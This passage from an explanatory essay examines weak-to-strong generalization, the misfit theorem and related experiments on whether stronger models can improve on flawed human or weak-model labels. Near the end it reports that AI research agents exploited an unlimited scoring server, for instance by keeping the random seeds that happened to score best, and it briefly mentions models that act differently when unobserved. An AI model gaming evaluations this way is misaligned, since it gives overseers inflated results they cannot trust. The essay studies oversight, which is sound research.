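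| Task and models | Standard | Reversed | Split by confidence | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen-1.8B to Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 69.20 | 68.65 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen-7B to Qwen-14B | 67.90 | 69.13 | 69.78 | 70.85 |
| CAI-Harmless, Qwen-1.8B to Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 96.08 | 95.70 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 61.70 | 44.67 | 61.70 | 61.72 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet to ViT-B/8 | 66.68 | 54.63 | 70.03 | 68.42 |

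Reversed cross-entropy alone beat the standard loss in all six HH-RLHF settings, but it lost in five of six on CAI-Harmless and was far worse on ImageNet. The better of the two combinations beat the standard loss in every setting, sometimes by less than 0.1 points. That comparison favors the combinations, because Xu and colleagues report each one's best result from four or five hyperparameter settings, while the plain losses had no such hyperparameters to tune. This selection could more easily explain the tiny gains on CAI-Harmless than the gains of about 3 points on HH-RLHF and ImageNet.

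## What does the result imply for humans supervising stronger AI?

The misfit theorem implies that a stronger model trained on flawed human labels can become more accurate than the humans who supplied them, but it doesn't give those humans a way to confirm that their own model has improved. Charikar and colleagues worry that people will have to guide AI models whose skills they don't fully understand, and they read the OpenAI experiment as a sign that "not all hope is lost". They prove only some of what they say about supervision and suggest the rest.

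### Theorems and suggestions

Under the theorem's conditions, a strong model trained only to match human labels improves on any labels that it cannot reproduce exactly. It can therefore outperform the humans who supervise it rather than imitate their flaws.

Charikar and colleagues suggest seeking supervisors with a large misfit, because they expect these to be the best at eliciting what the strong model already knows. They also propose combining several weak models to obtain a gain close to the sum of their misfits, although their theorems cover only one supervisor at a time. They compare this combination to a superhuman AI that learns from many people and discards each one's flaws.

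Averaging the supervisors' labels does not generally achieve that sum. In the earlier essay-grading example, the true grade is 2u and the strong model can compute only multiples of u. Suppose one supervisor grades essays as 3u + 2v and another as u + 2h, where h is neat handwriting, uncorrelated with the other features and also of mean square 1. Each supervisor has an error of 5 and a misfit of 4, and a strong model trained on either one's labels alone would have an error of 1. The misfits sum to 8, but the gain over either supervisor cannot exceed that supervisor's error of 5. The average of their labels is 2u + v + h, with an error of 2. The strong model learns the true grade, 2u, from these averaged labels, but its gain over them is only 2.

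Li and Cai prove the general version for linear classes. When a strong model trains on a weighted average of several supervisors' labels, its gain over that average never exceeds the best gain from a single supervisor. Putting all the weight on that supervisor therefore maximizes gain, but Li and Cai show that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best mixture. In the example, it leaves an error of 1, while the average leaves none. It is better to choose weights that minimize the strong model's error, since a large gain may only mean that the supervisor had a lot of error to remove.

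The average worked so well because one supervisor exaggerated differences in quality and the other understated them. If the second had graded essays as 3u + 2h, the strong model would have learned 3u and kept the exaggeration. Averaging many people's labels cancels flaws that differ from person to person, but a bias that most people share remains if the strong model can express it. Shared mistakes remain in a similar way in Xu and colleagues' analysis of random teachers.

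### Errors that a capable model can copy

A very capable model can probably express many human biases, especially if it has learned to predict human writing. Full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights, gives it even more freedom to fit those biases. If the model fits the human labels exactly, the misfit and the gain are both zero.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which reports the original OpenAI experiment, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues expected this outcome if data were unlimited. Real training uses limited data and few passes over it, and their results were mixed. In many cases, the strong models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. On the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, strong models with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, well before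 they had seen all the data once. In its account of the setup, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI explains that a model can lower its training loss by learning the supervisor's inaccuracies as well as the task. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large distillation experiments in which adding more labels eventually eliminated the gain, even when the two models differed greatly in capacity.

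Other results from Burns and colleagues are more encouraging. Larger strong models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. An extra training term that rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even against the weak labels, also helped. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. (This share is 0% if the strong model only equals its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would with true labels.)

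So under full fine-tuning, a model that can express a mistake will not necessarily learn it. Much depends on what the model learns first and when training stops. The misfit theorem does not address this, because it assumes that training has already reached the best fit.

### The same misfit can mean gain or loss

Even with a fixed representation and the best possible fit, misfit alone doesn't guarantee a gain. In the essay grader example, the labels 3u + 2v gave a misfit of 4 but a gain of either 4 or −4, depending on the true grade.

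Li and Cai give an exact formula that explains the reversal. For a linear class and squared error,

gain = F − A,

where F is the mean square of the part of the supervisor's mistake that the strong model cannot express, and A is the mean square of the part of the truth that it cannot express. A is the strong model's error floor, the error it would have even after training on perfect labels. When the true grade is 2u, the inexpressible part of the mistake is 2v, so F = 4 and A = 0. When the true grade is 2u + 2v, the supervisor's only mistake is u, which the strong model copies. Then F = 0 and A = 4. The misfit measures everything in the labels that the strong model cannot express, whether it is right or wrong.

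More unlabeled data would not show whether training helped. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, the same weak labels and the same trained strong model. The weak labels are 2u + z + v, and the strong model can express u and z but not v. The true labels are u/2 + v in the first world and −u/2 − v in the second. The misfit is 1 in both, but the gain is −1 in the first and 3 in the second. Without true labels, any method for deciding whether training helped must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

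A modest number of true labels can settle the matter. Expanding the squares in the definition of gain yields

gain = E[W²] − E[S²] − 2 E[T(W − S)].

The first two averages depend only on the models' outputs. Only one average depends on the truth, and a random sample of true labels can estimate it. The required sample grows as the gain approaches zero but does not depend on the size of the strong model's representation. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 true labels were enough to get the sign of every gain right 90% of the time when the same question about the truth applied to all the supervisors. When the questions were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

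It may be possible to collect a few hundred trusted labels when the truth eventually comes out, as with a forecast, or when experts can establish it with great effort. There are no such labels for work that nobody can check. A random sample can also miss rare inputs, which may be the ones a supervisor most needs to know about.

Equally accurate supervisors can differ in how much they help a strong model, as the essay graders did, and Li and Cai's formula shows that this difference can determine whether the model ends up more or less accurate than its supervisors. In one of their examples, the strong model can't get its error below 2, and the supervisors' average error is 5, made up of a large component of 4 and a small one of 1. If the strong model can express only the small component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, but if it can express only the large one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse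 than the supervisors' 5. These results cover linear classes under squared error, and the experiments use only synthetic data.

### Evidence from language models

Experiments on language models also suggest that it matters which kinds of mistakes a supervisor makes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. They paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong models of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. The strong model improved more on tasks where it had been less similar to its supervisor before training (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement). After they controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35. Much of the original correlation may therefore reflect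 that difference, and the experiment does not establish that dissimilarity causes the improvement.

The strong models started at 75.1% accuracy on average. Their supervisors, already fine-tuned on the tasks, scored 4.1 points higher, and after learning from them the strong models scored 7.4 points above their starting level. Some of this gain may come from knowledge that the strong models lacked. On questions that the supervisor answered correctly and a strong model trained on true labels got wrong, the weakly supervised model was right 42.2% of the time. Chance could account for part of this. But if some of it is real transfer, strong models also learn things from weak ones that training on true labels did not bring out. The misfit theorem excludes this possibility because it assumes that the strong model can already express the whole truth.

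Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If developers replace human supervisors with AI, shared mistakes could become harder to filter out. Human supervision may have the same problem. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work that found that image models trained on more data made mistakes more like those of humans.

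Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic theoretical result in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as personas, and alignment as a change in their proportions. The weak labels indicate which concept people want but distort its content. Under these assumptions, training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Having the strong model rewrite the labels first can reduce the error but generally does not eliminate it. A third procedure succeeds by using the weak labels only to identify the desired concept and taking the content from the strong model, but Somerstep and colleagues describe it as idealized and perhaps impractical.

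They tried a simplified version by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona with labels from four smaller models. Ordinary training on the labels made its answers less accurate. Rewriting the labels preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, while the third procedure did both. This doesn't contradict the misfit theorem, which guarantees improvement over the supervisor but doesn't rule out remaining error.

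Comparing the strong model only with its supervisor may be too lenient. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, argues that a weakly supervised model should also outperform the same strong model without weak supervision. Otherwise, a developer could report a gain over the supervisor even though training had made the strong model worse. The models in Goel and colleagues' experiment pass this stricter test on average.

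### Laboratory experiments in 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

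One of the agents' methods, which recovered 75%, kept only the half of the weak labels that best matched the structure of the strong model's internal features. This resembles the filtering in the misfit theorem, except that the method discards poorly fitting labels before training instead of relying on the strong model's failure to fit them.

According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions to a server that scored them against the true answers, and some exploited this, for example by keeping the random seeds that happened to score best. Although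 the winning methods train on weak labels, the search that found them relied on true ones, so people supervising a superhuman model could not run that search on tasks they can't score.

*Trust Functions* (2026) filters weak labels differently, by training a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether each label is correct. The strong model trains only on the labels predicted to be correct. It can then supervise a still stronger model, and the paper reports that the gains compound along the chain. A human supervisor has no readable activations, so a chain that starts with a human would need another way to estimate which labels are correct.

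### How people differ from weak models

Burns and colleagues say their setup may be easier than human supervision, partly because human errors may be easier for a model to copy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas GPT-4's pretraining did not specifically teach it to imitate smaller models. If so, F in Li and Cai's formula would be small, and the strong model would filter out little of the supervisor's error.

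The other difference is that GPT-4 may have seen something close to the answers during pretraining, because many of the test tasks resemble material that people have written about online. Superhuman knowledge would have no such source, and it may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues offer one piece of counterevidence, which is that models that had learned from images without any labels still clearly surpassed AlexNet when it supervised them.

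Burns and colleagues got their weakest result on ChatGPT preference data, which is probably their closest test to real human supervision. Strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. OpenAI concluded that ordinary human supervision could scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by having people with the knowledge of third graders supervise the strongest available models.

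### Lower error is not the same as alignment

In the theorems, the true answer T is given and any departure from it is an error. T is a physical quantity for molecules, but for human intent it is often unclear what T is, or whether one fixed function can represent it. Suppose a school wants longer essays and its teachers grade accordingly. A strong model trained on those grades that stops rewarding length has ignored what the school wants, yet its outputs and misfit are the same as those of a model that has corrected a bias. We can call the change an improvement only after deciding which of the teachers' preferences are mistakes.

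Even when T is clear, the gain is an average over the inputs used in training, so a model can have a lower average error than its supervisor and still fail badly on rare or unfamiliar cases. The theorems also don't cover models that pursue their own goals or behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is checking. Burns and colleagues did not test whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain accurate once developers trained another model to score highly on it.
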